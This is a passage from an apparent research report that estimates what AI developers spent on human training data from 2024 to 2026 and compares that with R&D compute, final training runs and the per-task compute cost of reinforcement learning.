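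The only figure for Surge's 2025 revenue is $1.4 billion, from *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026), which gives no source for it. Growth would then be 17%, which is slow for a year in which Scale's largest customers were looking for other vendors. Surge may have earned more, or it may have lost work to newer firms such as Mercor. For 2026 the estimate uses a wide range, from no growth to $2 billion.

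Surge's named clients are all large AI developers, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so nothing comes off for other customers.

### The newer and smaller vendors

Handshake began as a job site for college graduates and now recruits PhDs, lawyers and doctors to train models. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that its run rate from AI training, excluding the job site, was nearly $1 billion in April 2026, up from $550 million earlier. If Handshake stayed at its April rate for the rest of the year, it would earn roughly $900 million from AI training in 2026. Its 2025 revenue is less certain. Mercor's 2025 revenue was 47% of its final run rate, and applying that proportion to Handshake's $550 million gives about $260 million.

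Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* compares several of the other companies. It lists Invisible's 2024 revenue as $134 million, up 123% from the year before, and micro1's run rate in April 2026 as $300 million, up 140%. It also lists Turing at $300 million "in 2024", but that is the level Turing's recurring revenue reached during the year, up from $100 million, according to the company's announcement. If it rose steadily, Turing's revenue for 2024 was about $200 million, and some of that came from companies that don't develop models.

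The environment start-ups are harder to count. Most are tiny, but a few have grown quickly. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) describes a Paris company that builds simulated offices for AI training and also licenses corporate data. The licensed records existed before AI developers wanted them, so only part of Ooak's revenue pays for human data. Snorkel AI, the software companies that work with labs on environments, and the Chinese vendors also belong in this group.

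Some of the newer vendors' growth comes from money that used to go to older ones. Sacra attributes part of Handshake's growth to OpenAI and Google leaving Scale, and part to Meta pausing its contract with Mercor after a data breach in March 2026. Google alone had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, according to Sacra. If Google moved all of that to Surge and Handshake, their combined revenue would rise by $200 million, but Google's spending wouldn't change. Adding up only the growing vendors' gains would overstate the growth of the market.

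### The vendors' total

The next table adds these pieces together, in billions of dollars. It includes only sales to AI developers, as far as the figures allow, and the 2026 column covers the full calendar year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | 1.0–1.2 | 1.2–1.4 | 1.2–2.0 |
| Scale AI, data only (split assumed) | 0.6–0.8 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Mercor, model developers only | under 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.6–1.9 |
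| Handshake, AI training only | – | 0.1–0.3 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Turing, micro1 and Invisible | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.6–1.3 |
| All other vendors (assumed) | 0.3–0.8 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.8–2.5 |
| Developers' own staff (assumed) | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Total | 2.2–3.5 | 3.3–5.6 | 5.8–10.6 |
| Midpoint | 2.9 | 4.5 | 8.2 |

The last two components are guesses. "All other vendors" allows for dozens of small firms with no published revenue. The row for developers' own staff covers people such as xAI's tutors, whose pay is not part of vendor revenue. A thousand such people at $100,000 a year would cost $100 million, so the 2025 range allows for 1,000 to 5,000 of them across the industry.

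By the midpoints, spending grew about 55% in 2025 and will grow about 80% in 2026. The growth in 2026 is more certain than the level. Mercor and Handshake together will earn $1.8 billion to $2.7 billion more from AI developers in 2026 than they did in 2025. That would raise total spending 40% to 60% from its 2025 base of $4.5 billion, even if no other vendor grew. For the total to stay flat, other vendors' revenue from AI developers would have to fall by the same amount, and there is little sign of that apart from Scale's job cuts.

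The true totals for 2024 and 2025 have perhaps a four in five chance of lying inside these ranges, and the 2026 total has a somewhat lower chance. The ends of each range assume that all the low guesses or all the high ones are right at once, which is unlikely if the errors are independent, but some errors could run in the same direction. All the figures come from vendors, their investors or people who have seen their documents, and vendors have reason to look big. Some of the revenue is for testing models rather than training them, and few vendors separate the two.

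### What buyers have said they will spend

Reports about developers' budgets are scattered and cover different things. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending $1 billion on environments over the following year. The figure reflects a discussion rather than a purchase, and it excludes rubrics, demonstrations and anything else Anthropic buys from expert networks.

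One set of OpenAI documents showed data spending of $500 million, falling to $200 million a year. The fall now looks implausible. Mercor counts OpenAI among its top customers, and model developers were paying Mercor at a rate of about $1.8 billion a year in June 2026. If OpenAI accounted for a ninth of that, it would have been spending the whole $200 million a year on Mercor alone. When the documents were written, OpenAI may have expected machine-made data to replace most of what it bought, or models to need less human data as they improved.

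Adding Google's planned $200 million with Scale and the roughly $500 million a year that, by separate Forbes reporting, six Chinese developers pay to American firms gives the following sum:

$1.0 billion + ($0.2 to $0.5 billion) + $0.2 billion + $0.5 billion = $1.9 to $2.2 billion

This sum is well below the vendors' total for 2025 because it leaves out Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as smaller labs such as Reflection and Thinking Machines, and includes only one of Google's vendors. It therefore underestimates the whole market, unless Anthropic spent far less than it had discussed spending.

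A cruder estimate includes the missing buyers. Sacra says that eight AI labs and large cloud companies dominate spending. If each spent $300 million to $1 billion a year, together they would spend $2.4 billion to $8 billion, or $2.9 billion to $8.5 billion with the Chinese purchases. That range contains the vendors' whole range for 2025 and more than half of their range for 2026. It can't narrow the vendors' ranges, but it makes some claims unlikely. For example, to spend $20 billion a year, the eight would have to average $2.5 billion each, more than Mercor will earn from all its customers in 2026.

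### Chinese developers' purchases

Chinese developers' $500 million is about 11% of the 2025 midpoint or 6% of the 2026 midpoint, depending on which year it best describes. Split evenly, it comes to about $83 million a year for each of the six developers. American vendors' revenue already includes this money, so adding it to the vendors' total would count it twice.

The total should include what Chinese developers buy at home, though this seems to be much less. Osawa reports in *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* that investors valued a Chinese vendor at $1 billion when it had just $30 million in orders. It would take nearly 17 vendors of that size to match what the six developers pay American firms. There could be that many, since the Chinese market has long chains of small contractors, but individual orders are small. The Beijing developer's order for 100,000 questions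 and answers was worth only about $700,000.

The American vendor Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### Why some estimates are twice as high

The feature *Feeding the machine* gives an industry guess of more than $10 billion for 2025. That is over twice the midpoint here and nearly twice the top of the range. Mistaking forecasts and run rates for revenue would explain only part of the difference. Suppose someone took the largest number in circulation for each vendor around that time:

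| Vendor | Number used | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | forecast for 2025 | 2.00 |
| Surge AI | revenue, 2025 | 1.40 |
| Mercor | run rate, end of 2025 | 0.76 |
| Handshake | earlier run rate | 0.55 |
| Turing | run rate, end of 2024 | 0.30 |
| micro1 | run rate, April 2026 | 0.30 |
| Invisible | revenue, 2024 | 0.13 |
| Total | | 5.44 |

Even with every number inflated in this way, the total is about $5.4 billion, which is $4.6 billion short of $10 billion. Small vendors and in-house staff could account for up to $2 billion of the gap, at the top of the assumed ranges. The rest could be spending on things other than human data bought by AI developers. An estimate of the whole data industry might include what carmakers pay people to label road scenes, what ordinary companies pay for evaluations of their own AI tools, and what AI developers pay publishers for existing text.

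The difference may also come from counting subcontracted work more than once. In the Beijing order, the main contractor received 5 million yuan, the second 3 million and the third 1.2 million to 1.5 million. Adding up their revenue gives 9.2 million to 9.5 million yuan, nearly twice what the developer spent.

American expert networks mostly pay individuals, so there is probably less double counting in their figures. Some could still occur if, for instance, an environment start-up recruits its lawyers through an expert network, because the lab's payment appears in the start-up's revenue and part of it appears again in the network's. The estimate here includes no deduction for this because nobody has published how much vendors buy from one another. If those purchases were 10% of vendor revenue, the midpoint for 2025 would fall from $4.5 billion to about $4.0 billion.

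A figure of $10 billion may soon be right as an annual run rate. If spending grows steadily at 80% a year, the rate in December is about a third higher than the year's average. Developers that spent $8.2 billion in 2026 would therefore end the year spending at a rate of about $11 billion a year.

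## Comparing the human-data bill with the compute bill

Developers spent about $4.5 billion on human data in 2025. Two published comparisons of such spending with compute spending seem to contradict each other. Zhu and Kang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (2025) that data-labelling vendors had earned 3.1 times what it cost to train the leading models of 2024. Barber and Denain wrote in early 2026 that compute spending "will still dwarf" spending on environments.

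Both can be right, because they compare different things. Zhu and Kang compare most of what vendors earn with a small part of what developers spend on compute. Barber and Denain compare one kind of human data with all R&D compute, which is the computing used to develop models, including experiments, data generation and final training runs. In 2026, all human data together probably costs about a tenth as much as all R&D compute.

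### How Zhu and Kang got their ratio

Zhu and Kang added up the 2024 revenue of major human-data vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For compute, they added up the training costs of six models released that year: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 2. They counted only the final training runs, leaving out all earlier research and the cost of building data centres.

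The vendors' customers and the six models don't match. Google was a large customer of Scale AI, but none of the six models is Google's. The developers on the list also trained other models. OpenAI, for example, probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024, but released it in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Taking the middle of each range (the geometric mean) gives

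63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

Including GPT-4.5 would change the result a lot. By the figures in the previous section, Scale, Surge and Mercor together earned about $2 billion in 2024. If Zhu and Kang used similar numbers, a ratio of 3.1 implies that compute for the six models cost about $650 million. Adding GPT-4.5 would raise that to about $1.04 billion and lower the ratio to 1.9.

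Errors in vendor revenue affect the ratio less. Kourabi and Patel put Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, though that figure is probably a run rate. Using it instead of $870 million would raise the ratio from 3.1 to about 3.9. Zhu and Kang's revenue total includes some sales to customers that don't develop models, but it leaves out smaller vendors and developers' own staff, so these errors partly cancel out.

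Zhu and Kang's growth figures are harder to accept. They report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold, but the labelling market can't have grown that much. If the vendors' combined revenue was $2 billion in 2024, 88-fold growth would put it at $23 million in 2023. Scale alone earned a little over $600 million in its eight years before 2024, an average of $75 million a year, and its 2023 revenue was almost certainly above that average. Zhu and Kang say that the 88-fold figure is largely due to Mercor, which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annual recurring revenue, and they don't expect such growth to continue. The figure may be an average of the vendors' separate growth rates, which would give Mercor as much weight as Scale despite its much smaller revenue.

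The 1.3 figure covers the cost of selected final runs, and total compute spending grew much faster. Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year and Anthropic's has been quadrupling.

### Two models with assumed label prices

Zhu and Kang also examine two models whose developers published the training cost and the number of training examples. The Chinese developer MiniMax trained MiniMax-M1 on about 140,000 problems, using $500,000 of compute. At $100 a problem, the data would cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, which turns plain-language questions into database queries, was trained on 600 examples with $360 of compute. Zhu and Kang price those examples at $100 each too, for a total of about $60,000, or 167 times the cost of the compute.

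Both data costs are assumed rather than taken from purchase records. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that the MiniMax figure applies only if people wrote the labels, and not if MiniMax copied them from another model's output.

Zhu and Kang reply that even if the assumed price were ten times too high, data would still cost about 3 times as much as compute for MiniMax-M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. The two costs would be equal at $3.57 a problem and 60 cents an example, respectively, so almost any professional's time would cost more than the compute. But developers can also use open collections, as Reflection did for Beam.

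The compute costs are low because they cover only the reinforcement learning. Nobody can pretrain a useful language model for $360, so the SkyRL-SQL team must have started from a model that someone else had paid to pretrain. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) finds from MiniMax's accounts that the company spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025. The hypothetical $14 million of labels is 28 times the cost of one reinforcement-learning run, but only 10% of that year's R&D compute spending.

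### How much of R&D compute goes to final runs

Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and, at two Chinese developers, 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas, and models that the companies never released.

Developers rarely disclose what a final run costs, so Epoch AI usually estimates it from the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run:

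cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the true number was 2 × 10²⁵, and the chips had a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and achieved 25% of it in practice (their utilisation), the run took about 22 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it cost about $45 million.

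All three percentages are uncertain. OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024 combines $3 billion for training with $2 billion for research. The research figure is an estimate, because reporters learned only that OpenAI had booked $1 billion for the year and was spreading the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, but if it was three, R&D compute came to $6 billion and final runs accounted for 8% of it.

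MiniMax's share depends heavily on the training cost of its video model Hailuo 02, which may have been between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%. Z.ai's figure for R&D compute excludes hardware the company owns, so final runs probably took a little less than 12.3% of its R&D compute.

Even so, each company spent at least four times as much on R&D compute as on final runs, and OpenAI spent about ten times as much. If the same was true of the developers in Zhu and Kang's sample, using R&D compute as the denominator would lower their ratio from 3.1 to between 0.3 and 0.7.

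### R&D compute at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's R&D compute has grown quickly since 2024. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure, which puts 2025 at about $9.5 billion. Leaked accounts suggest that 2025 was a little higher. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's R&D expenses that year were $19.18 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, probably mostly for compute. Other cloud companies may have received some of the rest. (It is easy to confuse the $19.18 billion with the $19 billion projection, but the first is for all R&D expenses in 2025, including salaries, and the second is for compute alone in 2026.)

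The projection for 2026 may be out of date. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including compute for serving customers. If half goes to R&D, R&D compute would cost $25 billion, so $19 billion to $25 billion is a reasonable range.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, so R&D took 60% of the total. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's stock-market filing and combine the two uses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, and Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026) gives $9.9 billion for the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the 2026 total will be about $29 billion. If R&D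 takes 40% to 60% of that, R&D compute will be roughly $11 billion to $17 billion.

Part of that increase is due to higher prices. Dina reports that Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts for comparable compute.

These figures allow a fairer test of Barber and Denain's claim. They compared the $1 billion that Anthropic had discussed spending on environments with OpenAI's $19 billion of R&D compute, and noted that Anthropic is the smaller company. $1 billion would be 24% of Anthropic's own spending on R&D compute in 2025, so compute would hardly dwarf it. But most of the 12 months Anthropic was discussing fell in 2026, and in the first nine months of that year Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute of all kinds. If 40% to 60% of that was for R&D, $1 billion on environments would equal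 9% to 13% of the R&D portion.

Model developers together paid Mercor $559 million in the first half of 2026, about 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the same period.

### Limits from company accounts

Accounts can show the most that a company could have spent on human data, even when they don't list it. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's expenses were $314 million, according to Epoch AI. R&D compute took $142 million, serving customers $38 million and staff $48 million, which leaves $86 million for everything else, including marketing. Unless MiniMax recorded payments for human data under staff or compute, they came to no more than 61% of its R&D compute. (The $142 million for nine months is almost the same as Denain and Wu's figure for a full year, so one of the two periods is probably wrong.)

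For Z.ai, the same subtraction leaves $48 million in the first half of 2025, equal to 26% of its R&D compute spending. Anthropic spent $2.9 billion on everything other than compute in 2025, equal to 71% of its R&D compute spending, and that covered all salaries as well as human data. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they come from press reports. If the figures are roughly right, none of these companies can have spent more on human data than on R&D compute, and the true ratios must be well below these upper limits.

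### Ratios for the whole industry

A ratio for all developers requires an estimate of their total spending on R&D compute, because nobody has published the figure. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $14 billion on it in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had nearly as much computing capacity as OpenAI at the end of that year, though the range is wide. If Google DeepMind spent as much as OpenAI, the three together spent about $24 billion, before counting Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) or any Chinese developer. The table therefore uses an assumed total of two to three times what OpenAI and Anthropic spent.

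For 2024, it uses $5 billion for OpenAI and about $1 billion for Anthropic. The Anthropic figure is interpolated. The company's total compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to $6.8 billion in 2025, so a constant growth rate would put 2024 at about $1.7 billion, with 60% of that, or about $1 billion, for R&D.

Final runs are 9.6% to 22.6% of R&D compute, a range from the lowest to the highest of Denain and Wu's three shares. The human-data figure is the midpoint of the previous section's estimate. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

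| Year | Human data | R&D compute (assumed) | Human data ÷ R&D compute | Final runs (assumed) | Human data ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.9 | 12–18 | 0.16–0.24 | 1.2–4.1 | 0.7–2.5 |
| 2025 | 4.5 | 28–42 | 0.11–0.16 | 2.7–9.5 | 0.5–1.7 |
| 2026 | 8.2 | 60–126 | 0.07–0.14 | 5.8–28 | 0.3–1.4 |

Zhu and Kang's ratio of 3.1 is above the whole range for 2024, as expected, because their compute figure covers only six models. Their weaker claim, that human data cost more than final runs, may well have been true that year but is less likely to be true in 2026.

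The ratio of human-data spending to R&D compute spending is the right one for dividing a development budget, because experiments and failed runs come out of the same budget as experts' pay. But it describes what developers do on average, and can't show whether the next dollar would do more good spent on experts or on chips. It also can't show whether a particular task is worth its price, which depends partly on how much compute the developer will use on that task.

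The ratio of human-data spending to the compute cost of final training runs is more useful for estimating what it would cost to reproduce an existing model. A company that learns from the leaders which methods work can skip many of their experiments. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence of this in their data. MiniMax put a larger share of its R&D compute into final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. A year's human-data spending overstates what one model needs, because developers reuse tasks and environments for later models.

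Human data's share of the bill has fallen since 2024. Spending on it grew about 2.8-fold in two years, while R&D compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic grew five- to sevenfold. Zhu and Kang had expected the share to rise, with labelling costs growing quickly and compute growth possibly slowing. If OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than other developers, the share fell less than the table suggests, because the table uses the same multiple of their spending each year.

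Zhu and Kang also warned that human data would become the bottleneck for AI progress if its cost kept rising faster than the cost of compute. The falling ratio of human-data cost to compute cost removes that reason for concern, but an input can hold back progress even when it takes up little of the budget. Developers may spend little on tasks because they can't find enough good ones at any price.

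### What pretraining text would cost if developers paid for it

A much larger estimate of data costs comes from Kandpal and Raffel (2025), *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. They estimated that paying people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models, and about 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3.

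One estimate assumes that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. An hour's work then produces 1,800 words, at about $2.14 per thousand. At that rate, writing Beam's 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens would cost about $38 billion, if a token averages three-quarters of a word. That is more than twice what all developers together will have spent on human data from 2024 through 2026.

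Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low numbers. By their method, the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560 to write, while its 15th edition actually cost $32 million before printing. Even so, no developer paid the amount they estimate. Developers scraped most of the text from the web for free, although some have bought licences from publishers and social media companies. The estimate values work that people had already done for other reasons, and Kandpal and Raffel use it to argue that the people who did it deserve compensation.

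The $38 billion estimate is also a poor guide to what developers would spend if they had to pay for training text. Faced with that bill for 23.8 trillion tokens of ordinary web text, a developer would buy less text, choose it more carefully and train on it more times. Kandpal and Raffel cite research showing that a model can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality, which alone could cut the amount of text to a quarter. They suggest that researchers work out how best to divide a fixed sum of money between data and compute, as they already do when dividing a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text.

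## Matching the price of a task to the compute spent on it

How much a developer should pay for a task depends on how much compute it will spend running the task. A faulty $100 task is a small loss if the model attempts it eight times, but a large one if the model attempts it hundreds of times at several dollars an attempt. In August 2025, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize predicted that within about a year, labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task to post-train their flagship models, because the compute spent on each task would cost about that much.

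Mechanize sells hand-built coding environments, so it gains if labs believe the forecast. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* reports that Google held talks with Mechanize in August 2026 about hiring some of its staff and licensing its technology. But Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu published every number in their calculation, so readers can replace any they distrust.

### The calculation

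They multiply four numbers:

compute cost per task = tokens per rollout × price per token × group size × number of reuses

A reuse is one training run that includes the task, whether the run produces a released model or only tests an idea.

They used a token price of $15 per million, which xAI charged customers for Grok 4 output, because they reasoned that a developer that spends compute on training gives up the chance to sell it at that price. They based rollout length on about 20,000 tokens for SWE-bench Verified, already an old benchmark, and about 100,000 for the newer training tasks they had seen. Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing fivefold a year, so they projected 500,000 tokens. They used a group size of 64, which they attribute to the training of DeepSeek-R1, and assumed five reuses.

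500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per rollout

$7.50 × 64 rollouts = $480 per run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the task's life

At the 100,000 tokens of 2025, the lifetime figure is $480, so they also wrote that paying much less than about $500 per task was already inefficient.

If a task will use $2,400 of compute, a lab that buys it for $100 instead of $1,000 saves $900 but risks getting little from the $2,400. Mechanize made this argument and expected labs to move from machine-generated tasks and low-paid contractors to full-time experts who spend months building context and make each task individually.

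A better task can get more out of the same compute. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a training run at Surge AI on 1,700 tasks written by experts. If a task has a 5% pass rate and the grader only passes or fails, all eight rollouts in a group get the same score 66% of the time, so the model learns nothing from about two-thirds of the compute. Surge's experts instead wrote requirements that the grader could check separately. A rollout that meets 3 of 12 requirements scores 0.25, or zero if it breaks something that worked before. Rollouts that all fall short can then still differ in score, which at best triples the number of groups the model learns from. Surge also sells tasks, so it has an interest in this argument, but this part of it rests on arithmetic.

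### How many times a model attempts a task

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 in compute for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's 64 rollouts and five reuses make 320 rollouts, which is within his range. The estimates differ because Mechanize puts the cost of a rollout at $7.50.

A reader of the Redwood Research blog objected that Greenblatt's estimate was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred, guessing that labs would want about 100 training steps with about 100 rollouts in each, or 10,000 rollouts. That is reasonable for a whole run, but a run covers many tasks. Surge's run had 108 steps of 128 rollouts, or 13,824 in total, and each task got about eight. Reflection's Beam averaged about a hundred rollouts per task. A developer would have to use a single task in about a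 hundred runs like Beam's for it to get 10,000 rollouts.

Greenblatt agrees with the direction of Mechanize's argument, but thinks Mechanize overstates what labs will soon spend on the average environment by a factor of ten or more. He expects labs to train on many smaller tasks with shorter rollouts. He also points out that labs can buy more compute from an industry that already works at scale, while spending on environments is hard to increase quickly without waste. He guesses that labs will spend about a tenth as much on environments as on compute for reinforcement learning.

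The industry totals don't rule out developers spending ten times as much on compute as on tasks. If tasks and environments make up half of the $8.2 billion that developers will spend on human data in 2026, that ratio implies about $41 billion of compute for reinforcement learning. This would be a third to two-thirds of all R&D compute, which is high but possible. Equal spending would imply only about $4 billion.

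### How long a task stays useful

How many times a task is reused depends on how quickly models outgrow it. *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup* argues that once models have a skill, the value of any environment that teaches it falls towards zero, because the models can produce unlimited examples themselves.

If a fixed share d of tasks becomes too easy after each run, the average task lasts for

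1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … = 1/d runs

Using each task five times therefore corresponds to losing 20% of tasks per run. Beam's training suggests a faster loss. Beam went from reliably solving 10% of competitive-programming problems to 70%, so two-thirds of the problems it couldn't reliably solve before became easy in one run. At that rate a task would last for 1.5 runs, though harder tasks might last longer.

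Experiments are different, because they don't use tasks up. A researcher who tests a new training method usually starts again from the same weights, and the tasks are as hard for that model as they were the first time. Denain and Wu's figures give a rough idea of how much this adds. If reinforcement learning follows the pattern of R&D compute as a whole, where final runs take 9.6% to 22.6% of spending, the total compute spent on a task is about four to ten times what the final run spends on it. Five reuses is then a fair guess, and most of them are experiments. (Experiments often use smaller models, so in number there could be many more.)

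A developer can also repeat tasks within a run. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model on repeated passes over a fixed set of 767 software tasks, reshuffled before each pass. Two passes use as much compute as one pass with double the group size, so the formula has to include the number of passes as well.

### The same calculation in late 2026

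Token prices have gone up for the strongest models. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for Anthropic's model. Both companies cache the computation for text a model has already processed, so re-reading that text costs far less, at $0.40 per million tokens for OpenAI and $0.20 for Anthropic.

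The longest rollouts have grown about as fast as Mechanize expected. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba trained its flagship Qwen 3.8 at 700,000 tokens per rollout on tasks such as writing a whole code repository. Fivefold yearly growth from 100,000 would give a little over 800,000 by December 2026. But these tasks are unusually long. Surge limited its rollouts to a context of 262,144 tokens, and the Qwen run on 767 tasks had a context half that size.

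Some developers are also training models to be briefer. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that it trained that model to finish tasks in fewer tokens. Surge's model got briefer without a specific reward for it. Its median attempt on one benchmark fell from 150 steps to 98.

The next table starts from the longest rollouts and highest prices, then changes one assumption per row and keeps the earlier changes.

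| Assumption | Per rollout | Per task |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 tokens, all at $40 per million, 64 rollouts, 5 reuses | $28.00 | $8,960 |
| Only 100,000 of the tokens are output | $5.00 | $1,600 |
| Half the list price | $2.50 | $800 |
| Groups of 16 | $2.50 | $200 |
| Groups of 8, used in one run | $2.50 | $20 |

The second row matters because most of the tokens an agent processes are earlier context that it re-reads. Mechanize priced every token as output. Wang and colleagues describe their longest rollouts as processing around a million tokens, counting context again each time the model re-reads it. The row assumes 100,000 tokens of output at $40 per million, 100,000 of new input at $8 per million and 500,000 of re-reading at $0.40 per million, and ignores the small charge for writing to the cache. If output and re-reading were 300,000 tokens each, the rollout would cost about $13 instead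 of $5.

The number of rollouts per task makes an even bigger difference, ranging from 8 in Surge's run to 1,000 at the top of Greenblatt's estimate, a factor of 125. Group size alone varies eightfold, from Surge's 8 to Mechanize's 64. *ToolAnchor* (2026), a training run for agents that use tools, used 16. The number of rollouts is also the hardest number to check, because developers rarely say how often they reuse a task in experiments.

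The third row deals with the difference between a retail price and a developer's own cost. Training rollouts don't need immediate responses, so the fair comparison is with the discounted prices for customers who can wait. Anthropic halves its prices for work submitted in batches, and OpenAI takes 30% to 40% off for background requests. Both presumably still cover their computing costs at those prices. Greenblatt thinks the list price could easily be three times the cost.

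Mechanize would reply that the true cost is the lost sale, whatever the chips cost to run. That is right if the developer could have sold the tokens at full price. Anthropic may have been in that position in the third quarter of 2026, when it paid extra to get compute at short notice. A developer with spare chips at night would lose no sales by using them for training.

Retail prices also leave out some costs of training. The developer has to update the weights after generating the rollouts, and some chips are idle while the slowest rollouts finish. Wang and colleagues made training up to 1.85 times as fast on the same number of chips, partly by using the idle chips for other work.

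Chip rental prices offer a way to check the compute cost without using token prices. Surge used 64 Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, they cost about $4,600 a day, or $2.71 for each of the 1,700 tasks. Training would cost $19 per task for a week or $81 for a month. Even a month of compute would cost less than half as much as the tasks if they sold for $200 each, the bottom of the usual $200 to $2,000 range. The model was much cheaper to run than a frontier model, and Surge can reuse the tasks, but the human work was clearly the larger cost for this run.

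### The forecast and the prices labs pay

Mechanize's forecast period ended in August 2026. Most tasks that year sold for $200 to $2,000, the range Barber and Denain found, though Mercor charged up to $10,000. So labs pay a few thousand dollars for some tasks, but the typical task costs less than Mechanize predicted.

The comparison is less certain because Mechanize didn't specify whether it meant an exclusive or a shared deal. If an exclusive task costs four to five times as much as a shared one, the same work might sell for $600 shared or $3,000 exclusive.

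Labs have also kept using cheap tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, which would have cost $49 million at $2,000 each. They also describe SWE-smith, a method that plants bugs in working code. The bug might be a subtle error introduced by a model, a condition with its two branches swapped, or an old fix undone, and SWE-smith keeps it if at least one existing test then fails. Kourabi and Patel think leading labs probably combine methods like this with tasks from real code changes. Labs seem to be buying expensive tasks while still using cheap ones, whereas Mechanize expected them to switch to expensive ones.

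Hand-built coding tasks may need prices as high as Mechanize predicted. Mechanize pays its task designers $300,000 a year, or about $150 an hour, according to mimi's job listing *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer*. At that rate, $2,400 covers two days of a designer's salary. The designer has to come up with the idea and build the grader in that time, and Mechanize still has to pay its other costs.

Barber and Denain cite the $2,400 figure as an estimate of the compute that developers spend per task. It was a projection from 2025, and the table above shows how much it changes with the assumptions, so it shouldn't be used as a measurement.

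### The cheapest mix of human data and compute

Mechanize claims more broadly that data and compute are complements, so a lab that spends far too little on one wastes most of what it spends on the other. Economists study this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces. Here, the output is some measure of how much a model improves.

The most extreme complements work in fixed proportions. Suppose every task needs exactly 320 rollouts, and more rollouts teach nothing further. Then

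output = the smaller of (number of tasks) and (number of rollouts ÷ 320)

If tasks and rollouts are useful only in a fixed ratio of 320 rollouts per task, a developer with 1,000 tasks and 320,000 rollouts gains nothing from buying more of only one. The cheapest plan keeps that ratio at any prices, but the task and its compute don't have to cost the same. At $7.50 a rollout, each task gets $2,400 of compute whether the task itself costs $100 or $10,000.

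In practice a developer has some choice between more tasks and more rollouts. A more flexible formula allows for that:

Y = [aH^r + (1 − a)C^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, H is the amount of human data and C is the amount of compute. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight human data has. The number r, which is at most 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution:

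s = 1/(1 − r)

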